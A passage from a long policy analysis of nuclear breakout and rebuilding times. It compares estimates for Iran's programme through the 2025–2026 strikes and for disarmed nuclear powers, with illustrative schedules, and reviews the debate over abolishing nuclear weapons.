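Bukharin concluded that Russia's breakout capacity was no greater than America's. He was right over one year, but on these figures Russia would overtake the United States after about two and a half years, because the United States would run out of stored pits in the second year. He accepted that a longer surge would look worse for the United States, but doubted that Russia could afford one. He also thought that Russia's true pit capacity was probably closer to several hundred a year, and that by 2015 its missiles and bombers would have room for only about 500 extra warheads, in which case delivery systems would be scarcer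 than pits.

The stock of pits would matter even more if arsenals were small. Bukharin imagined both countries with 500 deployed warheads and the United States with no spares of any kind. Russia could then reach 2,500 warheads in a year, while the United States could add at most a few hundred. He suggested that the United States could guard against this by keeping 2,000 spare pits, which would alarm Russia less than finished warheads in storage.

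A state that had honestly disarmed would have no spare pits, so S would be zero and its rate of warhead production would depend on p. At the American target of 80 pits a year, making enough for a thousand warheads would take twelve and a half years, not counting the time to get the plant running. Its civilian plutonium would not change this, because the state would still have to make it into pits. Such a state could have its first weapon long before it had an arsenal. Destroying its spare pits and pit factories would slow the rebuilding of that arsenal far more than closing an assembly plant.

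## Official and intelligence estimates, and how they fared

Intelligence agencies estimate how soon a state could have enough fissile material for a weapon using the same calculations as outside analysts. Their governments also want to know how long the rest of the weapon would take, whether the state's leaders have decided to build one, and how much work they are hiding. The evidence on those points comes from defectors, stolen documents, intercepted messages and past behaviour, and usually has more than one plausible interpretation, so two agencies can agree to within a week on when a state could have the material and still differ by years on when it will have a weapon.

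US analysts thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, nearly four years earlier. The analysts were sure that Stalin wanted a bomb but misjudged how fast the programme was moving, and no inspectors had access to Soviet plants. With Iran before June 2025, the problem was almost the opposite, because inspectors regularly measured the uranium while outsiders argued over what the leaders intended.

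### From one year to zero

The 2015 nuclear deal held M (the time to obtain the material) at about a year for Iran. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in July 2019. *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (Lincy and Milhollin, 2025), a study for the Wisconsin Project, reports that Iran enriched uranium to 20% from January 2021 and to 60% from that April. Enriching uranium to 60% takes more than nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

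In *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* (June 2022), Albright and Burkhard concluded that Iran's breakout time had fallen to zero. Iran had 43.1 kg of 60% enriched uranium, which contained about 26 kg of U-235, just over the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. By the more common definition of breakout, which requires uranium enriched to 90%, Iran still needed a few weeks, starting from the same stock.

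Iran took almost three years, from July 2019 to June 2022, to make most of the progress that US officials had estimated would take one year. But Iran expanded its programme openly and in stages, and a government racing for a bomb would have gone faster, so the slower pace does not show that the officials were wrong.

Albright and Burkhard estimated that Iran could test a device or deploy a crude weapon within six months, and put nuclear weapons on ballistic missiles in a year or two. By their account, the main bottleneck in 2003 had been material, which Iran would have needed at least a few more years to produce. By 2022 the bottleneck was the weaponization time, W. More uranium could allow Iran to build more weapons, but it could no longer help Iran build the first one much sooner.

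The estimates of the next three years fit that pattern. Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% grew more than ninefold, to 409 kg in May 2025, and Lincy and Milhollin calculated that its centrifuges could enrich enough for five weapons in about a week, which they call a theoretical minimum. Slattery, Landay and Banco reported for Reuters in May 2026 that US intelligence agencies had nonetheless concluded that Iran would need three to six months to produce the material and build a bomb.

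| Estimate | Material | Crude device | Missile warhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright and Burkhard, June 2022 | zero | within six months | one to two years |
| General Milley, March 2023 | 10–15 days | several months | not given |
| US intelligence, before June 2025 | included in the next figure | three to six months | not given |
| Lincy and Milhollin, June 2025 | about a week, for five weapons | not given | not given |

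The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* similarly estimates that building the weapon itself would take months for a crude device and a year or more for a missile warhead. So in early 2025, one person could have said that Iran was a week away and another that it was more than a year away, even if both accepted the same inspection data.

W is also hard to estimate for a given end point, because it depends on work that Iran may already have done. According to Slattery and colleagues, US intelligence and the IAEA hold that Iran stopped trying to develop a warhead in 2003, while Israel and some experts contend that it secretly preserved key parts of the programme. If Israel is right, less work remained in 2025 than the US figure implied. Inspectors could not settle this by measuring uranium, and the Arms Control Association notes that weaponization is harder to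 detect than enrichment.

### The dispute over intent in June 2025

In mid-2024, before the crisis, US intelligence agencies dropped a long-standing statement that Iran was not undertaking the key activities needed to produce a testable device, according to Lincy and Milhollin. But in their annual assessment of March 2025, the agencies still judged that Iran was "not building a nuclear weapon" and that its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not ordered one. The two positions are compatible because scientists can do research that would shorten W without any decision to build a bomb. Their government may value the research because it keeps that choice open.

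Israeli officials believed that Iran had decided to speed up enrichment and weaponization, according to Just Security, an American law and policy journal. That April, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, compared Iran's position to having the pieces of a puzzle that it might one day put together. Grossi was describing Iran's capacity, and both governments could agree with him.

The disagreement mattered because breakout time runs from a decision. Suppose two governments both think a state needs six months to build a weapon. If one believes the state's leaders gave the order four months ago, it expects a weapon in two months. If the other believes they have given no order, it cannot predict a date, because they may never give one. A more accurate count of centrifuges would not resolve this disagreement.

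CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* attributes the differences between US and Israeli assessments to contrasting doctrines, assumptions and tolerance for risk, but cautions that its evidence comes from leaks, public statements and unofficial sources. Tolerance for risk should affect only how a government responds to an estimate, but it can affect the estimate too. An agency whose country is within range of Iranian missiles has good reason to treat ambiguous research as the start of a weapons programme.

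Israel attacked on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 21 June. The public evidence favours the American judgement. The Arms Control Association points out that neither government nor the IAEA presented any evidence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Israel may have had evidence it did not publish, and the attack made it impossible to see what Iran would otherwise have done.

### How far the strikes set Iran back

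Within days of the strikes, officials were giving incompatible accounts of the damage. An early US intelligence assessment held that the strikes had set Iran's programme back by only a few months. According to Fortune (2025), it found that the centrifuges were largely intact and that Iran had moved at least some of its highly enriched uranium beforehand. NPR's *Early intel assessment says Iran's nuclear program was only set back* (2025) reports that the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, called the first news report of this assessment "flat-out wrong" and maintained that the strikes had destroyed a key facility. Grossi thought Iran could resume enrichment in a "matter of months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran’s Nuclear Program*, while Vice President JD Vance admitted that the United States did not know whether the uranium had survived.

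The disagreement was partly about what "set back" meant. The White House meant damage to buildings, Grossi meant the time needed to restart enrichment, and the intelligence analysts meant delay to the programme as a whole. Uranium stored in a tunnel elsewhere can survive the destruction of the plant that produced it.

US agencies later settled on nine months to a year for Iran to build a weapon, up from three to six months before the strikes. These estimates imply a delay of three to nine months, with a midpoint of six, so the early assessment of a few months' delay was a little low but close. It was probably wrong about the centrifuges, though, since Slattery and colleagues report that the attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to have been operating.

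Losing three plants could set Iran back by only about six months because the plants had already done most of the enrichment. If Iran can reach its 60% enriched uranium, it needs only a small fraction of its former capacity to finish enriching it. The agencies have not published their reasoning, but they presumably allow most of the extra months for recovering the uranium and getting some centrifuges running.

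### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and President Trump gave preventing an Iranian bomb as one of the reasons. After two months of war, US agencies had left their estimate at nine months to a year, Slattery and colleagues report. Israel had hit a number of nuclear sites, but the American attacks had concentrated on conventional forces, the leadership and military industry. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of the Iranian programme, was not surprised that the estimate was unchanged, because the recent American strikes had not prioritised nuclear targets. He also said that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably in sites too deep for American bombs to reach.

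The estimate of nine to twelve months starts from a decision by Iran to build a weapon, and the agencies had not concluded that Iran had made that decision. The estimate was therefore the same in May 2026, almost a year after the strikes of June 2025. People sometimes read such a figure as a countdown, which would have been nearly over by then.

The surviving uranium would also have made it hard for further bombing to lengthen the estimate. The IAEA puts the 60% stock at about 440 kg, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. If an attack destroyed nine-tenths of it, Iran would have 44 kg left, slightly more than it had when Albright and Burkhard put its breakout time at zero. M would rise substantially only if almost all the stock were gone or out of reach. US officials considered sending ground troops to retrieve the uranium.

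The official figure does not reflect two effects of the war. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials have argued that strikes on Iran's air defences left it less able to protect its nuclear sites during a dash for a weapon. That would shorten R, the time other states need to respond, without changing breakout time. Albright thinks Israel's killing of leading scientists has made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. "Knowledge can't be bombed," he told Reuters, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed." MacKenzie and Spinardi's work on tacit knowledge supports his view, but nobody outside Iran knows how many people with the relevant experience are left.

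A truce on 7 April did not end the conflict. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described the war as entering its seventh month in September. Ben Ari's *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes* (2026) reported that in October Trump was holding off new attacks ahead of the US midterm elections.

### Estimates without inspectors

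Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since June 2025. A year later, the IAEA told its members that it was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" and had no information on the stock (Associated Press, *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war*, 2026). In the quarter before the agency's November 2026 board meeting, inspectors visited only the Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran said in a letter that talks on inspections cannot go ahead while the United States threatens further attacks (quoted in Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). The four Western powers that raised the matter at the board accused Iran of "stonewalling".

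The uranium's location can now only be inferred. The IAEA believes that about half of the 60% enriched stock was in tunnels at Isfahan. Albright's institute estimates that 265 to 287 kg is there, up to 80 kg is at the Fordow enrichment plant and the rest is at Natanz, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026). Iran had told the IAEA before the June 2025 strikes that it would move material if attacked. Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* notes that Iran had eight days to do so at Fordow before the United States bombed the plant, but it is unclear whether it did.

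Inspectors also do not know what enrichment capacity is left. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which the IAEA planned to inspect on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency still did not know the plant's exact location, its status or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has withheld monitoring data from its centrifuge factories since February 2021, so the gap in knowledge about its centrifuges is older.

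These gaps widen the range of plausible breakout times at both ends. If Iran can reach part of the stock and has a working plant that nobody has inspected, M could be a few weeks. The total would then depend on W again, as it did before the strikes, and might be three to six months or less. If the uranium is buried and no centrifuges are running, Iran would first have to dig it out and build a plant, which could easily take more than a year. Inspectors could have ruled out most of these possibilities in May 2025 by visiting.

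The published official range has not widened, although the agencies have lost their best source of data. It was three to six months before the strikes and is nine to twelve months now, so it still spans three months. The agencies may have other evidence, and Slattery and colleagues mention outlying assessments within the US government. Even so, an outsider would do better to treat nine to twelve months as the middle of a much wider range.

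Access also lets inspectors resolve false alarms. In January 2023 they took samples at Fordow that contained particles enriched to 84%, close to weapons-grade. By the end of February the IAEA had verified that Iran had accumulated no uranium enriched above 60%. If a similar finding emerged in 2026, perhaps from a foreign intelligence service, governments would have to guess what it meant. Fetter feared that such uncertainty would lead to hasty reactions.

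The strikes thus lengthened both breakout time (B) and the detection delay (D), possibly D by more. Before June 2025, inspectors would have discovered an open diversion at a declared plant within about two weeks, leaving most of the three to six months for a response. If Iran had started a secret effort straight after the strikes and kept to the US estimate, it would have finished between late March and late June 2026, and the IAEA would have had no way to detect it. Other governments might have noticed, since the United States watches Isfahan continuously and would probably see an attempt to remove uranium from the tunnels. It would be less likely to notice work on uranium that Iran had moved before the strikes.

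### Longer breakout time, higher risk

*Iran nuclear weapons risk higher than before attacks* (Iran International, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report that anonymous Western officials in June 2026 judged the risk of Iran covertly pursuing nuclear weapons to be higher than before the first strikes. The officials gave no probability. They referred to new IAEA data, which that summer consisted largely of what the agency could not verify. Such gaps make a covert effort more likely to go unnoticed, but they are not evidence that one exists.

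Separate evidence suggests that Iranian leaders have become more interested in a bomb. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* relays a *New York Times* report that US agencies believe Mojtaba Khamenei, who succeeded his father as supreme leader, wants a weapon more than his father did. Ynet's *Iran's Mojtaba Khamenei pursuing nuclear warhead, US intelligence says* (2026) goes further, reporting that he seeks a warhead for a long-range missile. If that is his aim, the relevant time is probably well over a year. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* reports that Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to the elder Khamenei and a former defence minister, said on Iranian television in October 2025 that if he could return to the 1990s, he would support building a bomb. His remark may have been meant for foreign listeners. Iran continues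 to deny that it seeks nuclear weapons.

By official assessments, Iran was further from a weapon in mid-2026 than in early 2025 but more likely to be trying to build one. Breakout time measures capacity and does not predict what leaders will decide. From June 2022 to June 2025, Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for at least one weapon and, by common estimates, needed six months or less to make a crude device. It had time to complete such a project about six times, but no weapon has appeared.

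This restraint neither confirms nor refutes the estimates. Events refuted the 1949 forecast because it gave a date, but a claim that Iran *could* build a bomb within six months would be refuted only if Iran tried and took longer. The three years without a bomb do suggest that Ali Khamenei's government saw more advantage in being close to a weapon than in having one.

Lincy and Milhollin observe that no country has ever illicitly diverted inspected material and rushed to build a bomb. They think the likely reasons are the risk of detection, isolation and attack. Iraq came closest with its unfinished crash programme of 1990. Fear of attack presumably restrained Iran too, but that deterrent is probably weaker after two rounds of bombing. Iran's leaders can also change their minds in much less time than it takes to build a plant.

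## Estimates for a nuclear power that has disarmed

No major nuclear power has disarmed, so nobody has seen how fast one could rebuild. Analysts have instead imagined countries, listed the tasks they would face and estimated how long each would take. In *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation* (2010), Scott Sagan asked whether disarmed states could rearm in "five days, five weeks, five months, or five years". He did not choose between them, and he spent much of the chapter explaining why existing measures of latency are a poor guide.

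### What earlier measures missed

Political scientists scored countries mainly on their industry and science. Stephen Meyer's 1984 index used ten indicators, including steel production and electricity supply. Meyer could not count specialists in electronics and explosives directly, so he checked whether a country made cars, or assembled cars and also made radios or televisions. By his index, 34 countries had the capacity to build nuclear weapons in 1982. Richard Stoll updated the index, assuming that any country could buy uranium, and got 48 countries for 1992.

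None of these indexes included whether a country had HEU or plutonium, and some of the results were odd. In a 2007 version by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, Trinidad and Tobago scored higher for 2001 than North Korea, which tested a weapon five years later. South Africa scored below full capability, although it had built six weapons and still held 450 to 600 kg of HEU.

Sagan argues that such indexes measure self-sufficiency, meaning whether a country could eventually build weapons without outside help, rather than latency. Almost any former nuclear power could do so, but the indexes cannot distinguish a state with a thousand pits in storage from one with no weapons material at all. That difference could change the rebuilding time by years.

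Engineers had paid more attention to the fissile material. In 1977 Albert Wohlstetter and colleagues estimated that an advanced country with this material in hand could have a bomb in one year. A country with a reactor but no separated material would need four years, and one starting from nothing would need at least six. Sagan noticed a scheduling problem in the four-year estimate. Wohlstetter's team had assumed a country could turn plutonium into metal while still building the plant to separate it.

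In 2006 Robert Harney and colleagues divided a first uranium weapons programme into 196 tasks. They calculated that six weapons would take 338 weeks at a normal pace and 260 weeks in a crash programme, a saving of less than a quarter. A country with a prototype enrichment plant would need 216 weeks for its first weapon. Sagan thought these figures could be too high or too low because the team had based them on American practice. Many countries would be less competent than the United States, but they could also skip much of its careful testing. A former nuclear power would have the competence and could still skip the tests, so the figures are probably too high for it.

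A 2005 study by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, used the histories of many countries instead. It found that they took an average of 14 years to produce significant quantities of material with centrifuges, and 10 years by reprocessing. Sagan objected to applying these averages to the present, because export controls had tightened and the countries differed greatly. The averages are an even worse guide for a state that has already mastered the technology.

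Sagan concluded that any general measure of latency is "likely to be a chimera", because even countries at the same technical level would take different lengths of time to build a weapon. An estimate has to start from a particular country, with a known stock of material, known plants and a stated goal.

### VERTIC's three countries

In their VERTIC study, Cliff and colleagues gave each of their three invented countries its own arsenal and nuclear industry.

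| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Recognized nuclear power | Nuclear power outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Treaty member that built weapons secretly |
| Warheads | 129 | 76 | 10 |
| Weapons material | HEU and plutonium | Plutonium | HEU |
| Delivery | Long-range missiles, submarines, aircraft | Short-range missiles, aircraft | Light bombers |
| Industry | Advanced | Developing, imports precision equipment | Developing, industrializing quickly |

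They then considered five levels of disarmament for each country. At level 1, the country dismantles its warheads and stops making material for weapons. At level 2, it also destroys the pits. At level 3, it also destroys all its HEU and separated plutonium and has inspectors at every nuclear plant. At level 4, it closes its enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civilian ones. At level 5, it closes all its nuclear facilities, including reactors.

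The levels are based on the supply of fissile material because Cliff and colleagues consider it the hardest part of a weapon to obtain. They think a state could replace a missing assembly site more easily, and less conspicuously, than a missing enrichment plant. They rank delivery systems lower still, since a state can convert ordinary aircraft and missiles. They give no numerical scores because the importance of each factor depends on what else the state has.

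**Country A** would not yet have disarmed if it kept warheads in storage, and it could put them back on its missiles and aircraft in hours or days. At level 1 it could shut its military enrichment plant, but this would make disarmament little harder to reverse, because its civilian plant uses the same technology. Level 4 would delay rearmament much more, but Country A would then have to import fuel for its power reactor. Cliff and colleagues doubted that states would give up their own plants before they had reliable foreign suppliers. They thought Country A would need several years to rearm from level 5, and probably no more than a decade, because earlier nuclear powers with dedicated programmes had built weapons in that time. A decade looks like a cautious upper limit for a state that has built weapons before, since the Manhattan Project took less than three years.

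Disabling **Country B**'s reactors and reprocessing plant might delay their restart by about a year, but this would not slow rearmament at level 1, because the country would still have 76 intact pits and would not need the plants. At level 4, its position is worse than Country A's. It has no enrichment plant and would need foreign equipment to build one, and sanctions would hurt it more.

**Country C** is the exception on delivery systems because it has only one type of bomber. Destroying or modifying those aircraft could set it back significantly, though Cliff and colleagues thought control of its HEU would matter more. Other governments would doubt its declarations because it had lied before. If the declarations were true, Country C could rearm from level 3 only by enriching uranium faster than other states could respond, which Cliff and colleagues thought improbable. Rearming from level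 5 would take perhaps a decade or more.

The same level can therefore mean different rebuilding times in different countries. Reaching it can also take years because destroying pits and material is slow. Cliff and colleagues suggested disabling pits awaiting destruction, so that a government that changed its mind in a crisis could not simply put them back into warheads.

### Newer estimates

In a 2025 paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Mayhew and colleagues used VERTIC's levels to draw up nine steps toward disarmament and estimated how long it would take to reverse most of the later ones. Adam Bernstein, who had spent his career at two American national laboratories, did the technical analysis. Unless they say otherwise, Mayhew and colleagues use "rearming" to mean producing at least ten weapons. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary and expect that producing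 only a few would take less time.

Their times are expert judgements with no published calculation, and several depend on how much of the civilian industry survives. They estimate that closing all military enrichment and reprocessing plants and plutonium production reactors would add about five years, but less if the state had a large civilian industry. France has already done part of this. In 2010 it told other governments that it had irreversibly dismantled its plants for making weapons material, and it let diplomats, experts and journalists visit them. But France has more than 100 tonnes of separated civilian plutonium on its territory, so closing those plants did little to lengthen the time it would need to rebuild.

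The delays they add also overlap. Disposing of all weapons-usable material adds at least two to five years, and eliminating every enrichment and reprocessing plant adds five to ten. Summing these to seven to fifteen years would count some work twice, because a state would be rebuilding its plants to replace the material.

Mayhew and colleagues also expect new manufacturing methods, such as 3D printing, to make pits cheaper to produce and the work harder to observe. These methods could shorten the estimated rebuilding time for states that still have fissile material, but would not help a state that has none.

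Most other recent studies of irreversible disarmament deal with definitions, politics and verification, and give few estimates of how long rebuilding would take. Nick Ritchie argued in a 2023 article, summarized by Mayhew and colleagues, that after a long enough pause a state would have to reinvent nuclear testing. MacKenzie and Spinardi made much the same argument about weapons design. Hassan Elbahtimy, one of the VERTIC authors, has since proposed making each partial step toward disarmament hard to undo, so that states would keep some of the benefit if the process stalled.

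### The published times side by side

Fetter and Oelrich estimate in *Verifying a Prohibition on Nuclear Weapons* that a state which revealed a secret arsenal in a disarmed world would have perhaps six months to two years to exploit it. That is roughly how long they expect other states to take to rebuild their own arsenals. The estimate does not measure how long the violator needed to build its weapons, since it might simply have kept old ones hidden through disarmament.

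| Estimate | What the state has | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff and colleagues | Intact warheads in storage | Warheads back on missiles and aircraft | Hours to days |
| Fetter, 1996 | Separated material and weapons experience | One bomb | About a month |
| Wohlstetter's team | Separated material, no weapons experience | One bomb | One year |
| Fetter and Oelrich | Monitored material, no weapons | Arsenals to answer a violator | Six months to two years |
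| Mayhew and colleagues | Material and a working pit plant | A substantial number of pits | Months to a year |
| Mayhew and colleagues | Material but no pit plant | A substantial number of weapons | Several years |
| Harney's team | A prototype enrichment plant, no weapons experience | One bomb | About four years |
| Mayhew and colleagues | No weapons-usable material | A substantial number of weapons | At least two to five years more |
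| Mayhew and colleagues | No enrichment or reprocessing plants | A few dozen weapons | Five to ten years more, perhaps longer |
| Cliff and colleagues | No nuclear facilities | Nuclear weapons, number not given | Several years to a decade |

Much of the disagreement comes from estimating the time to different end points. Fetter's estimate of a month and the Vienna paper's estimate of several years can both apply to a state that has kept its material but lost its pit plants. Fetter was estimating how long a state with recent experience would take to build one bomb, which it could do in a small workshop. Mayhew and colleagues were estimating the time to build a significant number of weapons, which would require something closer to a factory.

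The estimates for a state with no nuclear facilities are harder to reconcile. Fetter allowed one to two years to obtain material for a first bomb, while the Vienna paper gives five to ten years for a few dozen weapons. The larger number of weapons explains some of the gap, but the level of effort probably explains more, since the Vienna figure is most plausible for a government that keeps to a roughly normal budget.

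### A worked schedule

A schedule shows which of these differences matter. Imagine a large industrial state that disarmed five years ago, still runs power reactors and can call back many of its weapons staff. It might have ended up in one of three conditions:

- **Pits stored.** The state dismantled its warheads but kept the pits and its assembly site.
- **Material in bulk.** It destroyed its pits and pit plants, and keeps its plutonium and HEU in other forms under safeguards.
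- **Material gone.** It also disposed of the plutonium and HEU and closed its enrichment and reprocessing plants.

Whether the state with stored pits has disarmed depends on the definition. It would satisfy the minimum that Cliff and colleagues use, that no warheads remain. Kütt and Mian (2019), in *Setting the Deadline for Nuclear Weapon Destruction*, favour a stricter test, under which a warhead is destroyed only if the state would have to remake all its major components before using them again. They note that states commonly store the nuclear components for possible reuse and dispose of the rest.

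The durations below are illustrative, in months, and apply to a first simple warhead.

| Task | Pits stored | Material in bulk | Material gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall staff and reopen sites | 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Obtain material | 0 | 0 | 12–36 |
| Set up a small pit workshop | 0 | 3–12 | 3–12 |
| Make the first pit | 0 | 1–2 | 1–2 |
| Make the other components | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| Prepare an aircraft or missile | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
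| Assemble and check the warhead | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **3–7** | **6–17** | **15–41** |

The 12-month figure for obtaining material is the upper end of Fetter's range for building a new plant to separate plutonium from used fuel. The 36-month figure falls within the Vienna paper's range of two to five years.

The totals are smaller than the sums of the columns because some tasks can run at the same time. The state recalls its staff first and assembles the weapon last. It can obtain material while it sets up the pit workshop, so only the longer of those two tasks adds to the total. It can make the pit only after finishing both. Work on the other components and on delivery runs in parallel, and affects the total only if it takes longer than the work on the pit.

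For the state with no material, the fast case is 1 + 12 + 1 + 1 = 15 months and the slow case is 2 + 36 + 2 + 1 = 41 months. Assuming that every task runs at once would give 12 to 36 months, but this repeats the mistake Sagan found in Wohlstetter's figure. Assuming that the tasks run one after another would give 19 to 59 months.

A different task takes up most of the total time in each case. The state with stored pits mostly waits for replacements for the other components, which it discarded. The state with bulk material waits for its pit workshop. The state with no material waits for the new plant, and could spend a year setting up its pit workshop without delaying the first warhead.

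Lost skills would lengthen some of these estimates. If the state had disarmed 25 years ago, and setting up the workshop and making the other components now took 12 to 24 months each, a state with stored pits would need 14 to 27 months instead of 3 to 7, and one with bulk material would need 15 to 29 instead of 6 to 17. A state with no material would still need 15 to 41 months, since its engineers could relearn the weapons work while others built the plant. Its total would grow only if it had also lost the people who knew how to build such plants. After a generation, keeping pits might therefore save much less time than it would soon after disarmament.

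Safeguards do not change any of these totals. Most of the officials from non-nuclear states consulted by Mayhew and colleagues thought that IAEA safeguards on former weapons material would give enough confidence that it had permanently left weapons programmes. But one respondent from a nuclear power said that a change of national policy could reverse any such arrangement. In the schedule, a state with material in bulk does not need it until the pit workshop is ready, so if inspectors watched only the material, other governments might have only the last two or three months as warning, less the time taken to detect its removal.

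### One warhead and a usable force

Fetter and Oelrich argue that a violator would need dozens of weapons to deter other states from retaliating or rebuilding their own arsenals. It would want dozens more to allow for malfunctions, missile defences and attacks on its own sites. They put a militarily significant violation at between several dozen and a hundred deliverable weapons.

The time to a first warhead depends on the longest chain of tasks. After that, how quickly the state can build a force depends mainly on how fast it can repeat the slowest task. If the first warhead takes T months and the slowest task then limits production to r warheads a month, fifty warheads take T + 49/r months.

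The rates in the next table are also illustrative. The pit rate of one to four a month is between Los Alamos's rate from 2007 to 2011 and the current American target.

| | Pits stored | Material in bulk | Material gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warhead | 3–7 months | 6–17 months | 15–41 months |
| Slowest repeated task | Other components | Pits | Material or pits |
| Warheads a month | 5–10 | 1–4 | 1–3 |
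| Fifty warheads | 8–17 months | 18–66 months | 31–90 months |

Going from a first warhead to a force adds proportionally the most time for the state with bulk material, which needs three to four times as long to build fifty warheads as to build one. For the state with stored pits, assembly could instead limit the pace if the assembly site had decayed. Kütt and Mian note that most nuclear powers dismantle warheads at very few sites, often only one, and usually assemble them there too. Special rooms for the work are also scarce.

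Most of the answers Sagan offered could therefore be right for some state. Five days fits only a state that has intact warheads in storage, and such a state has not disarmed. Five weeks is close to Fetter's estimate for one bomb but shorter than any total in the schedule. Five months is realistic for a first warhead if the state has pits in storage. Five years could be right for fifty warheads if the state has only bulk material, or none.

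The schedule also suggests that Fetter and Oelrich's window of six months to two years may be too short. The ban they describe would forbid weapons and their components but allow monitored stocks of material, so the middle column would apply to states responding to a violator. Those states could probably build a first warhead within the window, but fifty only if nearly every task went well.

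## How rebuilding time was used in the debate over abolition

Governments cannot abolish the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons, at least within a generation. Supporters of abolition have argued that this knowledge makes a ban safer, because a state that broke the ban would soon face rivals with weapons of their own. Opponents have argued that it makes a ban dangerous, because every serious crisis could become a race to rebuild. Both arguments depend on how long rebuilding takes, but most people who made them gave only rough figures or none.

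### Deterrence without weapons

The idea that the mere ability to build weapons could deter goes back to March 1946. The Acheson-Lilienthal report, an American plan for controlling atomic energy that Ford quotes at length, proposed an international authority to own the dangerous plants everywhere. The authority could not have defended a plant against the army of the country where it stood. The report therefore proposed distributing the plants among the major powers. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs, so that "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage".

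The plan would have equalized M, the time to obtain material, across countries, but not W, the time to turn it into a weapon. Only the United States had built a bomb by 1946, so after a round of seizures it would probably have had new bombs well before anyone else. The United States put a version of the plan to the United Nations, where it failed.

Jonathan Schell, an American journalist who campaigned for disarmament, developed the idea most fully in *The Abolition* (1984). He wanted to abolish nuclear weapons without founding a world government, so he proposed to build on deterrence instead of replacing it. Under his treaty, states would destroy their weapons but keep agreed preparations for making them, at a defined level of readiness. Schell called this weaponless deterrence, in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation" (quoted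 in Ford). He argued that no government would rearm, because it could foresee that its rivals would do the same and leave it no better off.

Perkovich and Acton (2009), in *Abolishing Nuclear Weapons*, take Schell's scheme to mean rebuilding within weeks, and use "surge capability" for slower versions that would need months. They suggest that a rebuilding time of weeks might also keep allies of the former nuclear powers from seeking their own weapons, but they are not sure that months would be fast enough for that.

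After the Cold War, analysts proposed arrangements under which states could have rebuilt faster or in larger numbers, mainly because they would have kept more of their weapons programmes. In a 1993 study for RAND, an American research organization, two analysts wanted the major powers to keep a few weapons and be able to rebuild many hundreds, or even one or two thousand, within months. In 1997 the defence analyst Michael Mazarr described "virtual nuclear arsenals", in which states would take warheads off their missiles and store the parts. They could then restore a few dozen weapons within days or weeks. A state that had destroyed its pits and pit plants could not rebuild as fast as either proposal envisaged.

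The US government has accepted part of this reasoning. Ford, then its special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, said in 2007 that the ability to rebuild would have to help deter breakout from a world without nuclear weapons. The administrations of George W. Bush and Barack Obama planned to hold fewer warheads in reserve once the weapons factories had recovered. But their plans are weak evidence that factories could replace all warheads, because they intended factories to replace spare warheads while many others stayed on missiles and bombers.

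The ability to build nuclear weapons does affect how other governments behave. After North Korea's first test in October 2006, Condoleezza Rice, the US secretary of state, hurried to Tokyo to reassure the Japanese government, and Japan's foreign minister then said that his country did not need nuclear weapons. Ford interprets this as an ally benefiting from its unused ability to build them. But Japan was influencing a friend that wanted to prevent proliferation, which is much easier than deterring an enemy.

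South Asia provides a closer test of Schell's theory. In 1993 James Woolsey, then director of the CIA, judged that India and Pakistan could each assemble nuclear weapons within a very short time, though neither had openly done so. India tested in May 1998, and Pakistan responded with its own tests 17 days later. Schell's theory predicts such a quick response, but the prospect of it did not stop India from testing, and both countries have had open arsenals ever since.

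Fetter and Oelrich make a more modest claim. They would make a return to nuclear weapons as difficult and slow as possible, and do not want states to stand ready to rebuild. They still expect the remaining knowledge to deter cheating, because a violator would know its advantage would be "short-lived".

### The race objection

In *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), Thomas Schelling, an economist who had helped to found the theory of nuclear deterrence, complained that hardly any of the policy statements then calling for abolition considered what would happen in a major war. No country had nuclear weapons when the Second World War began in 1939, but the United States invented, built and used them before it ended, and countries in a disarmed world would not have to invent them again.

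Schelling argued that if war looked likely, a prudent government would expect its rivals to begin rebuilding and would therefore begin too, even if it would have preferred not to. This could happen without any government having planned a violation. He wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis", and predicted that a dozen or so countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans", rehearse them, and prepare to attack each other's nuclear facilities.

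Decades earlier, in passages that Ford quotes, the strategist Herman Kahn argued that a country with an industrial base ready for rearmament could sign arms control treaties more safely, because an opponent would gain little by cheating. But he also warned in 1960 that if a disarmament agreement broke down, the side with a clear lead might attack, telling itself that it was doing the world a service by ending the arms race before a new balance of terror formed. The two positions are consistent if a country can respond quickly to a violation in the first case but not in the second.

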